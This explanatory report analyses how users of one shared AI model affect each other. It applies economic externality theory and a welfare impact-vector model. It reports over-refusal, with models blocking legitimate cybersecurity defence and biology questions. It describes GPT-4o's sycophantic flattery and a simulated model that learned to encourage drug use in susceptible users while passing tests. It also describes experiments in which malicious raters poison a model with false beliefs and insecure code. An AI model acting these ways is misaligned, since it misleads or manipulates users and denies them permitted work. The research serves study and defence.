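# Externalities in AI alignment: how users of a shared model affect one another, and how training rules could limit it

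## What is an externality, and when do users of one AI model impose one on each other?

In economics, an externality is an effect of one party's action on another who did not agree to it and neither pays nor receives anything for it. Factory smoke is the textbook case. The idea applies to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people want them to pursue, because a developer typically trains one model for many people to use. Suppose a hundred people ask the same assistant medical questions. Sixty want it to tell them the likely diagnosis and the odds frankly, while forty want it to be cautious and readily refer them to a doctor. The developer has to choose one style, and whichever it chooses, some users will get a style shaped by other people's preferences.

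Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, treat this as a problem of social choice, the study of how a group turns conflicting preferences into a single decision. In their view, a designer should aim to regulate externalities when choosing an alignment protocol, the whole procedure that turns people's reported preferences into a deployed model. Whether the word "externality" fits depends on its definition, which varies among economists.

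### What economists mean by the word

Pigou's *The Economics of Welfare* (1920) distinguishes what an investment yields to the person who makes it (its private net product) from what it yields to everyone (its social net product). Self-interest leads people to consider only the private product. The two differ when A, while serving a paying customer B, also helps or hurts other people, and nobody can collect payment from those A helps or enforce compensation for those A hurts. For example, a lamp at the door of a private house also lights the street, chimney smoke dirties a whole town's washing, and rabbits from one landowner's game preserve spread onto the neighbour's fields. Pigou made an exception for the rabbits when the neighbour is the landowner's tenant, because the two can settle the damage through the rent. Where no contract connects the parties, he thought the state could tax activities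 that harm outsiders and pay bounties on those that benefit them. Economists call this internalising the externality, which means making whoever causes an external effect take it into account, whether by price, by rule or by design.

In *The Problem of Social Cost*, Coase (1960, reprinted in Coase, 1988) objected to framing the problem as A harming B and the law restraining A, because sparing B harms A. In one of his examples, a confectioner's machinery disturbs a doctor at work. Restricting the machinery would protect the doctor's work but reduce the supply of sweets. Similarly, when cattle stray onto cropland, the choice is "meat or crops". Coase asked which harm was more serious, and the answer depends on the amounts involved.

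The assistant has the same structure. Training it to hedge gives forty people what they want and makes it worse for the other sixty, while training it to be blunt does the reverse, so neither group is in the polluter's position. The encyclopedia entry at Econlib calls the distinction between positive and negative externalities semantic. That is clearly true here, because the same increase in frankness helps people who want bluntness and harms people who want caution.

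If every setting hurts somebody, the presence of an externality is not by itself a reason to change the setting. Buchanan and Stubblebine (1962), in *Externality*, complained that economists relied on the concept without defining it rigorously, and they worked out which externalities are worth correcting. They called an externality Pareto-relevant when some change, together with a payment between the parties, could leave the person who bears it better off and the person who causes it no worse off. The economist Lynne Kiesling, writing at Knowledge Problem, illustrates the test with a gardener whose neighbours enjoy her flowers. Suppose one of them offers her $20 to plant more. The externality is relevant if she would plant more for the money. If she already has all the flowers she wants to plant, the payment produces no more flowers, so there is nothing to correct, even though the neighbour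 still enjoys a benefit without having bought it.

Some invented figures show how this applies to the assistant. Say the model is frank, and each of the sixty would want at least $1 a month to give that up, while each of the forty would pay $2 a month for caution. The forty could offer $70 between them. They would gain caution worth $80 to them, the sixty would receive $70 for something they value at $60, and both groups would come out ahead. This externality is Pareto-relevant. Now cut the forty's valuation to $1 each. They can raise only $40 against the other side's $60, so the model stays frank, the forty still dislike it, and no bargain could improve matters for both groups. (Dollars stand in here for strength of preference. As a real yardstick they would favour the rich.)

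Users of an assistant do not strike such bargains, because they do not know one another and nobody can sell a share in how the model behaves. More generally, as Coase explained in *The Firm, the Market, and the Law*, arranging a deal can cost more than the deal would bring. He made the same point about governments, which must spend money to find out what each side would pay, and he concluded that most externalities should probably be left alone. A developer who wants to internalise the effect by design would likewise have to spend money to learn how much forty people mind, as well as that they object.

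The idea of an externality is older than the word, which Coase traced to Paul Samuelson's papers of the 1950s. According to Medema (2020), theorists of that decade studied how externalities upset the conditions for an optimal allocation of resources in a competitive system, and paid little attention to the kind of pollution that concerned Pigou. Work on shared models takes its mathematics from this abstract tradition and takes from Pigou the claim that externalities are a real-world problem that needs fixing.

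### Why a model's manner resembles a public good

Bread is a private good. As Buchanan puts it in *Pure and Impure Public Goods*, nobody else places any value on your loaf, so the right amount is the one at which the value you place on a little more equals the cost of making it. A public good is one that everybody receives in the same quantity, so the right amount is the one at which the value of a little more, added up across everybody, equals the cost. Buchanan observes that this formula also works for bread, because everyone else's valuation of your loaf is zero.

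A shared model is one deployed model, with one set of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), whose behaviour affects many people. The value of a change to that behaviour must therefore be summed over all of them. A user can buy more hours with the assistant, but she cannot buy extra caution in its training for herself while everyone else keeps the old amount. Some of the values in the sum are negative, because forty people would pay for a degree of caution that sixty others would pay to remove. Treating caution as a public good in this way is consistent with calling it an externality, since Buchanan and Stubblebine listed public goods among the forms an externality can take.

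A model's manner is only partly like a public good. Pigou gave the lighthouse as an example of a service whose provider could not conveniently charge its users (Coase replied that English lighthouses did charge), whereas a developer can easily shut out people who do not subscribe. Users can also ask the assistant for a different tone. To the extent that the model complies, its manner becomes a private good again, and users conflict only over what instructions cannot change.

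### Products that follow the majority's taste

*Preference Externalities* (Waldfogel, 1999) contains the closest earlier idea to that of users affecting one another through a model. It explains why even a market with several sellers often fails to offer a product for each taste. Because a restaurant has fixed costs, a person in Fargo, North Dakota, who wants Afghan food will find an Afghan restaurant only if enough other people there want one too. Each customer's satisfaction therefore depends on how many others share her taste.

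A group of consumers can suffer from the presence of people who do not share its tastes. In Waldfogel's example, a fruit seller needs ten customers to stay in business. Five people will eat only apples, and another five prefer bananas but will settle for apples. An apple seller attracts all ten and opens. Then five people arrive who will eat only bananas. A banana seller can now attract ten customers, which leaves the apple seller with five. The apple seller closes and the apple eaters get nothing, although nobody acted against them. Waldfogel compares this to the tyranny of the majority, but notes that the group causing the harm need not be the larger one. If a seller needed only one customer, both fruits would stay on sale.

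Waldfogel looked for the pattern in 1997 data from 246 American radio markets. The number of stations aimed at black listeners, and the share of black people who listened, rose with the size of the local black population. The size of the white population had no effect on either, or possibly reduced them. He found much the same between Hispanic and non-Hispanic listeners, and between listeners far apart in age. The study compares cities in a single year, so it does not show what happens in one city as its population changes, but the effects within and across groups differ sharply.

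Newspapers are closer to the AI case. Daily newspaper markets tend to support a single product, as *Preference Externalities in Media Markets* notes, so readers affect one another mostly through what that newspaper prints. *Who Benefits Whom in Daily Newspaper Markets?* describes how additional readers can improve a newspaper for people who share their preferences, while groups whose preferences differ substantially can hurt each other. A shared model also has a high fixed cost and is a single product whose character depends on the mix of people it serves. Publishers respond to the preferences of paying readers. AI developers respond to paying users too, but they also train the model directly on people's stated preferences, so a person's influence also depends on whether her choices entered the training data.

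### How people's choices enter the model

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare two answers to a question and pick the better one, and the developer collects many of these picks. In one common version, a second program, the reward model, learns from the picks to predict which answers people will favour, and scores new answers. The developer then repeatedly adjusts the assistant so that it produces high-scoring answers more often. Other versions train the assistant directly on the picks, without a reward model.

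Wojtowicz and colleagues point out that this method pools everyone's choices without directly addressing how to combine conflicting preferences. Pooled RLHF keeps no record of who chose what, so a 60–40 split between a frank answer and a cautious one looks the same whether a hundred people were each slightly torn or two camps firmly disagreed. Because the model has a single set of parameters, one person's choice on a question about headaches can also alter the answers other people get to different questions. The people choosing may be paid annotators who never use the product, in which case they impose this effect on users. When developers train on users' ratings, users impose it on one another.

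### Four relations that the word can cover

Economists' definitions leave open who acts and who bears the effect, and writers on AI have mostly treated a system's operator as the one who acts. In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) distinguish direct alignment, in which an AI system pursues goals consistent with those of its operator (whoever creates, runs and controls it), from social alignment, in which its goals take into account the welfare of everybody it affects. In one of their examples, Mark builds a recommendation model to maximise engagement on a social network, finds that it is sharply increasing political polarisation, and does not change course. The system is directly aligned because it does what Mark wants, but it is not socially aligned.

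Externalities make up the gap between the two. Korinek and Balwit count an AI system's effect on people as an externality if those people have not consented to it and receive no compensation from whoever benefits. Internalising these effects means giving them their proper weight, which need not reduce them to zero. A system that creates a great deal of value but displaces some jobs may still be well worth having, they say.

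This definition puts the system and its operator on one side and everyone else on the other. Users who affect each other count among "everyone else", and the distinction does not single them out. A developer could achieve perfect direct alignment, with a model that behaves exactly as the developer intends, while the sixty and the forty go on imposing costs on each other. It helps to keep four relations apart:

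- A user affects another user through training. The ratings of a person who likes frank answers shift the model, and a person who wanted caution receives the shifted model.
- A user affects another user through the model's outputs. Someone has the assistant write a fake product review, and another user reads it and buys the product. The model itself has not changed.
- A user affects someone who does not use the model. An employer screens job applicants with a system that discriminates unfairly, a case that Korinek and Balwit mention.
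- The developer affects everyone. Mark's network is one instance. Another is automation that depresses wages across the economy, which Korinek and Balwit class as a pecuniary externality, one that works through market prices.

The rest of this report is mainly about how users affect one another through training. The person who causes this effect may only have answered a question honestly, and she cannot see whom her answer affects. A ban on fake reviews or a law against discriminatory hiring would not prevent it, because it arises inside a procedure that the developer designs. The relations do overlap, however. Wojtowicz and colleagues illustrate their theory with preferences over kidney allocation and trolley problems as well as chatbot responses, and a person can care how a model allocates kidneys without ever using it. Their mathematics requires only that she have a preference about what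 the model does.

### Is being outvoted an externality?

Few people would object to calling it an externality when a user lies about her preferences to pull the model her way. Wojtowicz and colleagues say that such misreporting "imposes welfare externalities on others". The term is harder to apply when users are honest. If sixty people truthfully said what they liked and forty others lost, it seems natural to call the result simply a disagreement.

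There is a good case for not calling the minority's loss an externality. An externality is usually defined as falling on someone who is not a party to the decision, and a user who rated answers alongside everyone else was a party to it. Faring worse than the majority also doesn't prove that anything went wrong. In *Fixed Costs and the Product Market Treatment of Preference Minorities*, Berry, Eizenberg and Waldfogel (2014) accept that markets with large fixed costs offer majorities more variety, but caution that this alone does not show a bias against minorities. Pigou did not count every loss either. He argued that when a better machine cuts the earnings of people who own the old ones, buyers gain through lower prices exactly what the owners lose, so private and social product do not diverge. Korinek and Balwit hold that where a society genuinely disagrees, it has no settled preference for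 an AI system to follow, in which case the minority can hardly complain that the model departs from one.

I would not want to rest much on these arguments in the case of a shared model, however.

The first assumes that taking part implies consent, which is plausible when people have accepted the voting rule. But users of an assistant do not choose how a developer weighs their ratings, and many of them never rate anything. In Pigou's example, the sellers' loss equaled the buyers' gain because both came from the same price. No price links the sixty and the forty, so a mild liking on one side can override a strong dislike on the other. The loss also remains when there is no agreed social preference, just as the confectioner's machinery disturbed the doctor whichever of them had the better claim.

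So the word fits, provided that it carries no accusation. Coase wrote of "harmful effects" instead in 1960, because economists who found an "externality" tended to assume that the government should eliminate it. Being outvoted is an externality in the descriptive sense, and Buchanan and Stubblebine's test shows when it is also something to correct. If caution is worth $40 in total to the forty users who want it, and frankness is worth $60 in total to the other sixty, a rule that counted everyone's losses would still choose the frank model. The two groups disagree, but there is nothing to correct. If caution is worth $80 to the forty, the vote is still sixty to forty for the frank model, even though the hundred users together value the cautious one more.

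## Has one group's feedback or use changed a deployed model for others?

This has happened at least twice at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. In one case, users' ratings probably helped to make a model flatter everybody. In the other, a training reward meant for a "nerdy" personality changed how the model wrote for people who had not chosen that personality. Experiments suggest that a few determined raters might be able to alter a shared model, and that people who use the same model tend to produce similar work. Developers also now openly block some legitimate requests because other people might misuse the answers.

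### GPT-4o's flattery

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning that its responses pleased users at the expense of honesty. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of 27 April, began restoring the previous version on 28 April, and then published two explanations.

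The first, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. A few days later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained the training in more detail. OpenAI scores a model's practice answers with several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like them, and the weight of each signal shapes how the model behaves. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving the model's memory of users and fresher data. OpenAI believed these changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Users sometimes favour agreeable answers, so the ratings had probably amplified the shift towards flattery.

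OpenAI called this an early assessment, and the assessment does not establish how much the ratings contributed. To measure their effect, the company would have had to train the same model without the ratings and compare the two, and it reported no such comparison. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI had seen memory make flattery worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

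OpenAI also did not break the ratings down by who gave them, so we can't tell from this episode whether people who enjoy flattery overrode people who dislike it. Some of the harm may have fallen on the raters themselves. A person can give a compliment a thumbs-up today and regret months of compliments later, which fits OpenAI's remark about short-term feedback. Economists call harm that people do to their future selves an internality. A user who rated flattery highly may have caused an externality as well as an internality.

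A small group of users influenced the outcome in a second way, for which the evidence is better. Before the release, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving the update to some users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. Those who tried it seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and the release process had no test for sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update because of the trial users' positive reactions, and later called that decision wrong. A few people's reactions therefore helped decide what everyone received, whatever effect their ratings had during training. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, and OpenAI acknowledged that no single default could suit them all.

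### A verbal habit that spread beyond its setting

The second case reveals more about the mechanism. Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models developed a habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a feature that let users choose a personality for ChatGPT. To train the "Nerdy" personality, the company had used a reward for playful language, which also happened to favour mentions of creatures. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the reward tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" above other answers to the same problem.

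Conversations using ChatGPT's Nerdy setting produced 2.5% of its responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as other conversations. The remaining third of the mentions appeared in responses to people who had not chosen the setting, so OpenAI tracked mentions during training both with and without the Nerdy instructions. They rose by nearly the same proportion in both conditions, although OpenAI had applied the reward only in the Nerdy one.

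OpenAI thinks recycled text helped the habit spread. Developers often take answers a model produced during training and use them as examples for it, or a later model, to imitate. Once some of the rewarded answers mentioned goblins, the examples did too. The company retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, but GPT-5.5 had already begun training. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy setting, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 had with the setting off. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in its training examples, and later found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons too.

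The goblins were a side effect of serving the people who chose Nerdy. They came from a reward that OpenAI wrote, not from those users' feedback, and the company said only that its evidence "suggests" transfer from the Nerdy training. The case still raises doubt about whether users can escape one another's influence by choosing their own tone. A developer has to train the model to offer the choice, and that training can change what the model does for people who never use it.

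### Votes from a few people

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether pooling ratings from many users protects a model from any one of them. They imagined a malicious user who can write to the model and rate its answers but cannot edit the training data. They simulated this user's ratings, mixed them with a public dataset that stood in for everyone else's, and retrained a small open model. They then checked their results on a second model.

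They then asked the model to choose between a true and a false statement about an animal that does not exist. It picked the false statement 5% of the time before the attack and 51% or 65% afterwards, depending on the version of the attack. For false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to about 81%, and it was still 73% when ordinary ratings outnumbered the malicious ones by a hundred to one. The model's score on a test of general knowledge barely changed, so a developer who watched only that score would have missed the attack.

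Questions with two options make the attack look stronger than it would be in conversation. When Hillel and colleagues asked open questions about the invented animal or the news, the model mostly answered from its earlier knowledge. In a preliminary run with a larger dataset, half of it malicious, the model gave false answers only 16% of the time. The exception was computer code, where the attacked model wrote a known security flaw into 60% of its solutions. The researchers suspect that it is easier to push a model towards something it already does occasionally than to teach it a new fact. They describe the effect under a second training method as comparable, but report only 11% for it in the two-option test. They could not examine any safeguards that commercial developers may have.

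*LLM Hypnosis* hypothesizes that everyone else's ratings offered so little protection because they concerned other topics, while the malicious ratings all pushed the model the same way on one topic. If this is right, honest ratings could have the same effect. For example, enthusiasts for an obscure diet could shift a model's advice about it by rating honestly, because hardly anybody else would be rating answers on that subject. The experiment did not test whether honest minorities have this effect.

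In an earlier simulation, a small group's influence did not spread to other users. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small open model on ratings from simulated users seeking something like therapy. Some of these users gave good ratings when the model encouraged a harmful habit, such as drug use. Even when they made up only 2% of the population, the model learned to recognise them from details of their background and encourage the habit, while it still behaved properly with the other 98%. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between this model and the original.

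Most users in that simulation therefore suffered no externality from the susceptible 2%. But the susceptible users affected one another, because the model learned from each one's ratings how to treat the next. When Williams and colleagues tested their models more widely, the learned harmful behaviour consistently carried over to related subjects, and often to quite different kinds of task.

A group's influence may depend on what other users reward, which would explain these results. In the therapy simulation, the other 98% withheld their approval when the model encouraged harmful habits, so the model got the most reward by telling the two groups apart. In the experiment with the invented animal, nobody else rated answers about it. OpenAI mentions no reward that discouraged goblins outside the Nerdy setting. One group's feedback therefore seems likely to spread most easily where other people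 give no feedback on the same behaviour. If others do object, the effect may stay within the group as long as the model can tell the groups apart; if it cannot, the theory of pooled preference labels predicts that the minority tends to lose. None of these studies tested this explanation by varying the amount of opposing feedback.

### Work that grows alike

Users can also affect one another even if the model stays the same. A story is original only by comparison with other stories, so if an assistant offers two writers the same plot and both use it, each story makes the other less original.

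*One Tool, One Taste?* (2026) describes a 2024 story-writing experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser. Writers with access to a model's ideas produced more novel and more useful stories, and the least creative writers gained the most. But the stories written with AI were more similar to one another, because writers anchored on what the model had offered them. This is Pigou's distinction between private and social product, since each writer gained from the assistance while other writers and readers bore the loss of variety.

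Studies of other kinds of work found similar results. Padmakumar and He found that content was less varied when people wrote with help from a model trained to follow instructions. Anderson and colleagues found that people who used ChatGPT to come up with ideas produced less distinct ideas than people who used a different creativity tool. The comparison is useful because both groups had help. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) also cites Moon, Green and Kushlev, who found that essays by humans added roughly two to eight times as much to collective variety as essays by GPT-4. This is weaker evidence about assistance because it compares people with a model writing alone. Part of the cause may lie in the models' own answers. The Community Alignment study compares the variety of those answers with that of people.

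The size of the effect should depend on how many people use the same model. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) varied the share of people who worked with an AI agent on the same task. When they all used the same agent, individual work was better and took less effort, but variety across the population declined as more people adopted it. This resembles traffic congestion, where each extra driver slightly delays everyone else.

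Researchers disagree about whether AI assistance itself causes the loss of variety. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) extended Doshi and Hauser's experiment by generating 300 plots from ten different AI personas. Writers who drew on these plots produced stories as varied as those of writers without AI, and possibly more varied when each writer saw only one plot. The paper suggests that the loss comes from giving everyone the same assistant. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity* also found that more varied agents helped preserve variety, as did closer back-and-forth between person and AI. In these experiments, though, the researchers deliberately designed the variety, which people who use the same app with its default settings do not get.

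*Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies), concludes that people who work with AI produce more similar output "in some settings". It also found that the benefit to individual creativity varied too much between studies to be expected from AI in general. Many of the experiments give every participant the same task. In ordinary use people bring different tasks to the assistant, so the loss of variety may well be smaller.

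Some evidence from outside the laboratory concerns AI systems other than language models. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a study by Riedl and Bogert of 52,000 chess players who used AI analysis. The players improved, but they converged on similar opening moves, which reduced the variety of strategies on the platform. They may have converged partly because some openings are better, an explanation that does not apply to stories.

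### Refusals meant for somebody else

People who defend computer systems ask many of the same questions as people who attack them, and a biologist's questions can resemble those of someone trying to make a weapon. A developer who wants to stop dangerous users may therefore turn away harmless ones too, which researchers call over-refusal. Possible misusers create the risk, the developer sets a rule to protect outsiders, and legitimate users bear part of the burden.

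In August 2026, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, acknowledged that the biology safeguards on its model Fable 5 would often block legitimate questions and send them to a less capable model. The safeguards used classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect dangerous requests. Anthropic accepted the wrongly blocked questions because misuse in biology could be catastrophic. In another post, it explained that its classifiers block a "safety margin" of harmless and low-risk requests close to dangerous ones, and that it had made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. The effects extend beyond biology, since Anthropic said that a newer classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine programming.

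OpenAI has made a similar choice about cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, automated monitors send suspicious requests to GPT-5.2 instead of the more capable GPT-5.3-Codex, and they sometimes reroute legitimate work by mistake. Users can regain access by verifying their identity, which is a smaller burden than losing the better model, though OpenAI recognises that the arrangement may not suit everyone.

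The company expects to affect only "a very small portion of traffic", but the effect on some users could still be large. In an invented example, if security work made up 1% of all requests and the monitors diverted half of it, they would affect only 0.5% of traffic, but security professionals would lose the better model for half of their work. To judge the burden, one would need to know the share of requests diverted for each profession.

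Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, come closest to providing one. They collected 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams protect live computer systems from professional attackers. Every request was legitimate, yet the three models they studied refused 12.2% of them. The refusals were concentrated in particular kinds of work:

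- 43.8% of requests for help with system hardening, which means closing off weaknesses before an attacker can use them
- 34.3% of requests for help with analysing malicious software
- none of the requests for help with reading system logs

The models refused 30.5% of requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of other requests. They also refused 21.8% of requests in which students stated that they had permission or belonged to the defending team, compared with 11.6% of the rest. When the researchers removed these statements from the same requests, refusals fell to 13.7%. Campbell and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned to distrust claims of permission because attackers make them too. If so, past liars have imposed an externality on everybody else by making honest explanations less useful.

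The researchers identified refusals by searching for typical phrases, and the percentages include vague answers and suggestions to consult a professional. The models date from 2024, so current ones may refuse at different rates.

Other professions may fare better in ordinary work. *TRIDENT* (2025) gave models 2,000 safe questions in each of law, finance and medicine. General-purpose models wrongly rejected fewer than 1%, and models built as safety filters rejected fewer than 1.2%. This is consistent with the cybersecurity result, because routine professional questions seldom look like attempts at misuse. Criminal law is harder, and *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) found that small models that a court or law office could run on its own computers also refused more when the request invoked legal authority. The burden seems to depend less on a person's profession than on how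 closely the task resembles wrongdoing.

There is also some evidence about social groups. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) tested models with personas from different demographic groups and found that false refusals varied with the persona, the model and the task. But a persona in a prompt is a weak substitute for a real user from that group. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) looked instead at the groups that harmful requests target, and found that models refused requests targeting some groups more often than requests targeting others. The groups that the models protect less are at a disadvantage, and their members need not be users.

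### Which routes have the strongest evidence

Refusal rules are the clearest example of one group's use changing a deployed model for others. They operate in products people use today, and developers say they block some legitimate requests to prevent misuse by others. How much these rules burden each group is much less certain.

Two field events suggest that training on one group's feedback or use can change a deployed model for others. The evidence of cause is better for the habit of mentioning goblins, because OpenAI measured it with and without the setting under which training had rewarded it. GPT-4o's flattery did more harm, but OpenAI made several changes at once, and how much user ratings contributed is unknown. The evidence for both events comes from OpenAI's investigations of itself.

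The best-supported laboratory finding is that using a model makes people's work more similar, which several teams have observed with human participants. It ranks below the field events because the effect depends on how people use the model, and varied assistants can reduce or remove it. The idea that a few voters could change a model for everyone ranks last because it rests on simulated ratings and small models. Apart from the insecure code, its large effects appeared when the model had only two answers to choose from.

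## How can a model's effect on every user be written as one vector?

Measuring how much one user's feedback harms another requires a way to calculate each person's welfare from the model that the developer deploys. A large model has billions of parameters and answers questions of every kind, so listing its effects person by person would be impractical. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a short list of numbers summarises the model's choices across all questions well enough to calculate each user's welfare with simple arithmetic.

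### From features to welfare

Features are measurable properties of a response, such as how frank or plainly worded it is. A feature map, φ, turns a question x and a response y into a list of k numbers, φ(x, y), one for each feature. Each user n has a preference vector, θ_n, which lists the weight she puts on each feature. Her utility, meaning how good the response is for her, is the inner product of the two lists. This is the sum of the feature values, each multiplied by its weight.

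u_n(y | x) = φ(x, y)·θ_n

For example, someone who weights frankness at 5 and plain wording at 1 gets a utility of 7 from a response that scores 1 for frankness and 2 for plain wording.

The theory deals with choice problems, z, each made up of a question x and two possible responses, y and y′. Only the difference between the responses matters, so Wojtowicz and colleagues define the feature difference α_z = φ(x, y) − φ(x, y′). User n gains α_z·θ_n from getting the first response instead of the second. If this number is negative, she prefers the second.

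People do not always choose the response they like better. The Bradley–Terry rule, which is standard in work on RLHF, assumes that user n picks the first response with probability σ(α_z·θ_n), where σ(a) = e^a/(1 + e^a) is the logistic function. She picks the first response half the time if the two are equally good for her, 73% of the time if the first is better by 1, and 99.3% of the time if it is better by 5. The deployed model follows the same rule with its own parameter vector θ, picking the first response with probability σ(α_z·θ).

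Welfare needs a baseline, and Wojtowicz and colleagues use a model that flips a coin between the two responses. A model that picks the first response with probability p picks it p − ½ more often than the coin would, and each extra time is worth α_z·θ_n to user n. Her welfare is the average over all choice problems:

U_n(θ) = E_z[(α_z·θ_n)(σ(α_z·θ) − ½)]

Here E_z is an average over choice problems, each weighted by how often it comes up once the model is in use (the deployment distribution). A user with negative welfare would do better with the coin. Beating the coin is a low bar for a commercial product, but this baseline cancels out when one compares two models.

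The user's weights are the same in every choice problem, so one can take θ_n outside the average. What remains inside is the model's impact vector, ψ:

ψ(θ) = E_z[α_z(σ(α_z·θ) − ½)]

U_n(θ) = θ_n·ψ(θ)

Each of the k entries in ψ measures how much more of one feature the model delivers than the coin would. Wojtowicz and colleagues compare ψ to quantities of goods and θ_n to the values a consumer puts on them. As with a public good, all users receive the same quantities and differ only in how much they value them.

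If the designer gives person n's welfare a weight w_n, and the weights sum to 1, the group's welfare is θ̄·ψ, where θ̄ is the weighted average of everyone's preference vectors. To justify adding welfare in this way, Wojtowicz and colleagues cite a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Under this theorem, a social preference must be a weighted sum of individual utilities if it obeys the standard axioms of expected utility and is indifferent whenever every individual is. The theorem does not determine what the weights should be.

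### Three users and two choices

Suppose an assistant faces only two choice problems, equally often. In the first, it chooses between a frank answer and a cautious one that are otherwise alike, so α = (1, 0). In the second, it chooses between plain and technical wording, so α = (0, 1). Three users, A, B and C, count equally. A has the preference vector (5, 1), so she strongly wants frankness and mildly prefers plain wording. B and C both have (−2, 1), so they want caution but share A's mild preference for plain wording.

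For a model with parameters (θ₁, θ₂), the impact vector is

ψ = (½(σ(θ₁) − ½), ½(σ(θ₂) − ½))

Each entry has a factor of ½ because each problem makes up half of the assistant's use. A model that copied A's preference vector would give the frank answer 99.3% of the time and the plain one 73% of the time. Its impact would be about (0.247, 0.116). A's welfare would be 5 × 0.247 + 0.116, or about 1.35, while B and C would each get −2 × 0.247 + 0.116, or about −0.38.

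Since σ lies between 0 and 1, each entry of ψ lies between −¼ and ¼, and the developer can set the two entries independently through θ₁ and θ₂. The impact space, the set of impact vectors that models can reach or approach, is therefore a square. The average preference vector is (⅓, 1), so mean welfare is ψ₁/3 + ψ₂, which is highest at a corner of the square.

| Model's behaviour | Impact | Welfare of A | Welfare of B and C (each) | Mean |
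|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank, plain | (¼, ¼) | 1.5 | −0.25 | ⅓ |
| Cautious, plain | (−¼, ¼) | −1 | 0.75 | ⅙ |
| Frank, technical | (¼, −¼) | 1 | −0.75 | −⅙ |
| Cautious, technical | (−¼, −¼) | −1.5 | 0.25 | −⅓ |

The utilitarian optimum is the frank, plain model. Frankness is worth 5 to A, which is more than the total of 4 that caution is worth to B and C (2 each). B and C would do better under a coin flip, even though they make up two thirds of the users.

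This outcome depends on comparing A's weight of 5 with B's and C's weights of 2 each. The weights come from the choice rule, which treats consistent choices as a sign of strong feeling and so favours people who click carefully. A weight of 2 on caution corresponds to picking the cautious answer 88% of the time. If B and C had picked it 93% of the time, their weights would be about 2.6 each, for a total of 5.2, and the optimum would switch to caution.

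### Why a few parameters are enough

In the example, two parameters could set two choices independently, but a real assistant faces far more choice problems than there are features, so it cannot set each choice separately. We can add a third problem, as common as the other two, in which the assistant chooses between an answer that is both frank and plain and one that is neither, so that α = (1, 1). The model picks the first answer with probability σ(θ₁ + θ₂), which its behaviour on the other two problems already determines. One might expect this to prevent the model from achieving some welfare outcomes.

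Theorem 1, the main result of Wojtowicz and colleagues, shows that it does not. According to the theorem, the impact space is

{E_z[t_z α_z] : −½ ≤ t_z ≤ ½ for every z}

where t_z is the probability of the first response minus ½. In this formula every t_z varies on its own, as if the developer could dictate the answer to each problem separately. So a model with only k parameters can match, or come as close as one likes to, any pattern of welfare that case-by-case control could produce.

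For example, suppose a policy for the three problems always picks the frank answer in the first, the plain answer in the second, and the answer that is neither in the third. No values of θ₁ and θ₂ come close to producing this policy, but its impact vector is (0, 0) because the third choice cancels the first two. A model with parameters (0, 0), which flips a coin every time, has the same impact vector. Averaged over the three problems, A, B, C and anyone else whose utility is linear in these features would be exactly as well off with either.

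Geometrically, the formula adds line segments, one for each choice problem. Each segment points along α_z and is longer the more often its problem comes up. The resulting shape is called a zonotope. Two perpendicular segments make the square, and the diagonal segment from the third problem turns it into a hexagon. With finitely many problems, the shape has flat sides, so it is a polytope. It is convex, so it contains every point between any two of its points. It is also symmetric about the origin, because reversing the sign of θ reverses all the model's leanings, and therefore ψ.

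Under the theorem, each impact in the interior also corresponds to exactly one parameter vector in the span of the deployment problems, which is the set of vectors formed by scaling and adding the α_z. The restriction to the span is necessary because some weights may not affect any choice. For instance, if no choice problem involves humour, the developer can give humour any weight and the model's choices will stay the same.

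One can picture the proof as a search for the top of a hill. Wojtowicz and colleagues define a function

Φ(θ) = E_z[log(1 + e^(α_z·θ)) − ½ α_z·θ]

whose slope at θ is exactly ψ(θ). To find the parameters that produce a target impact ψ₀, look for the peak of θ·ψ₀ − Φ(θ). The slope at a peak is zero, which means that ψ(θ) = ψ₀. Within the span, Φ curves upwards everywhere, so there can be only one peak. There is a peak whenever the target lies inside the impact space. Far out in any direction, Φ grows at a rate equal to the farthest reach of the impact space in that direction. An interior target does not reach so far, so the expression eventually slopes down.

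Writing a model's effect on every user as one vector is useful because a developer could first decide what that effect should be, and then solve for the parameters that produce it.

### Why the best model is slightly out of reach

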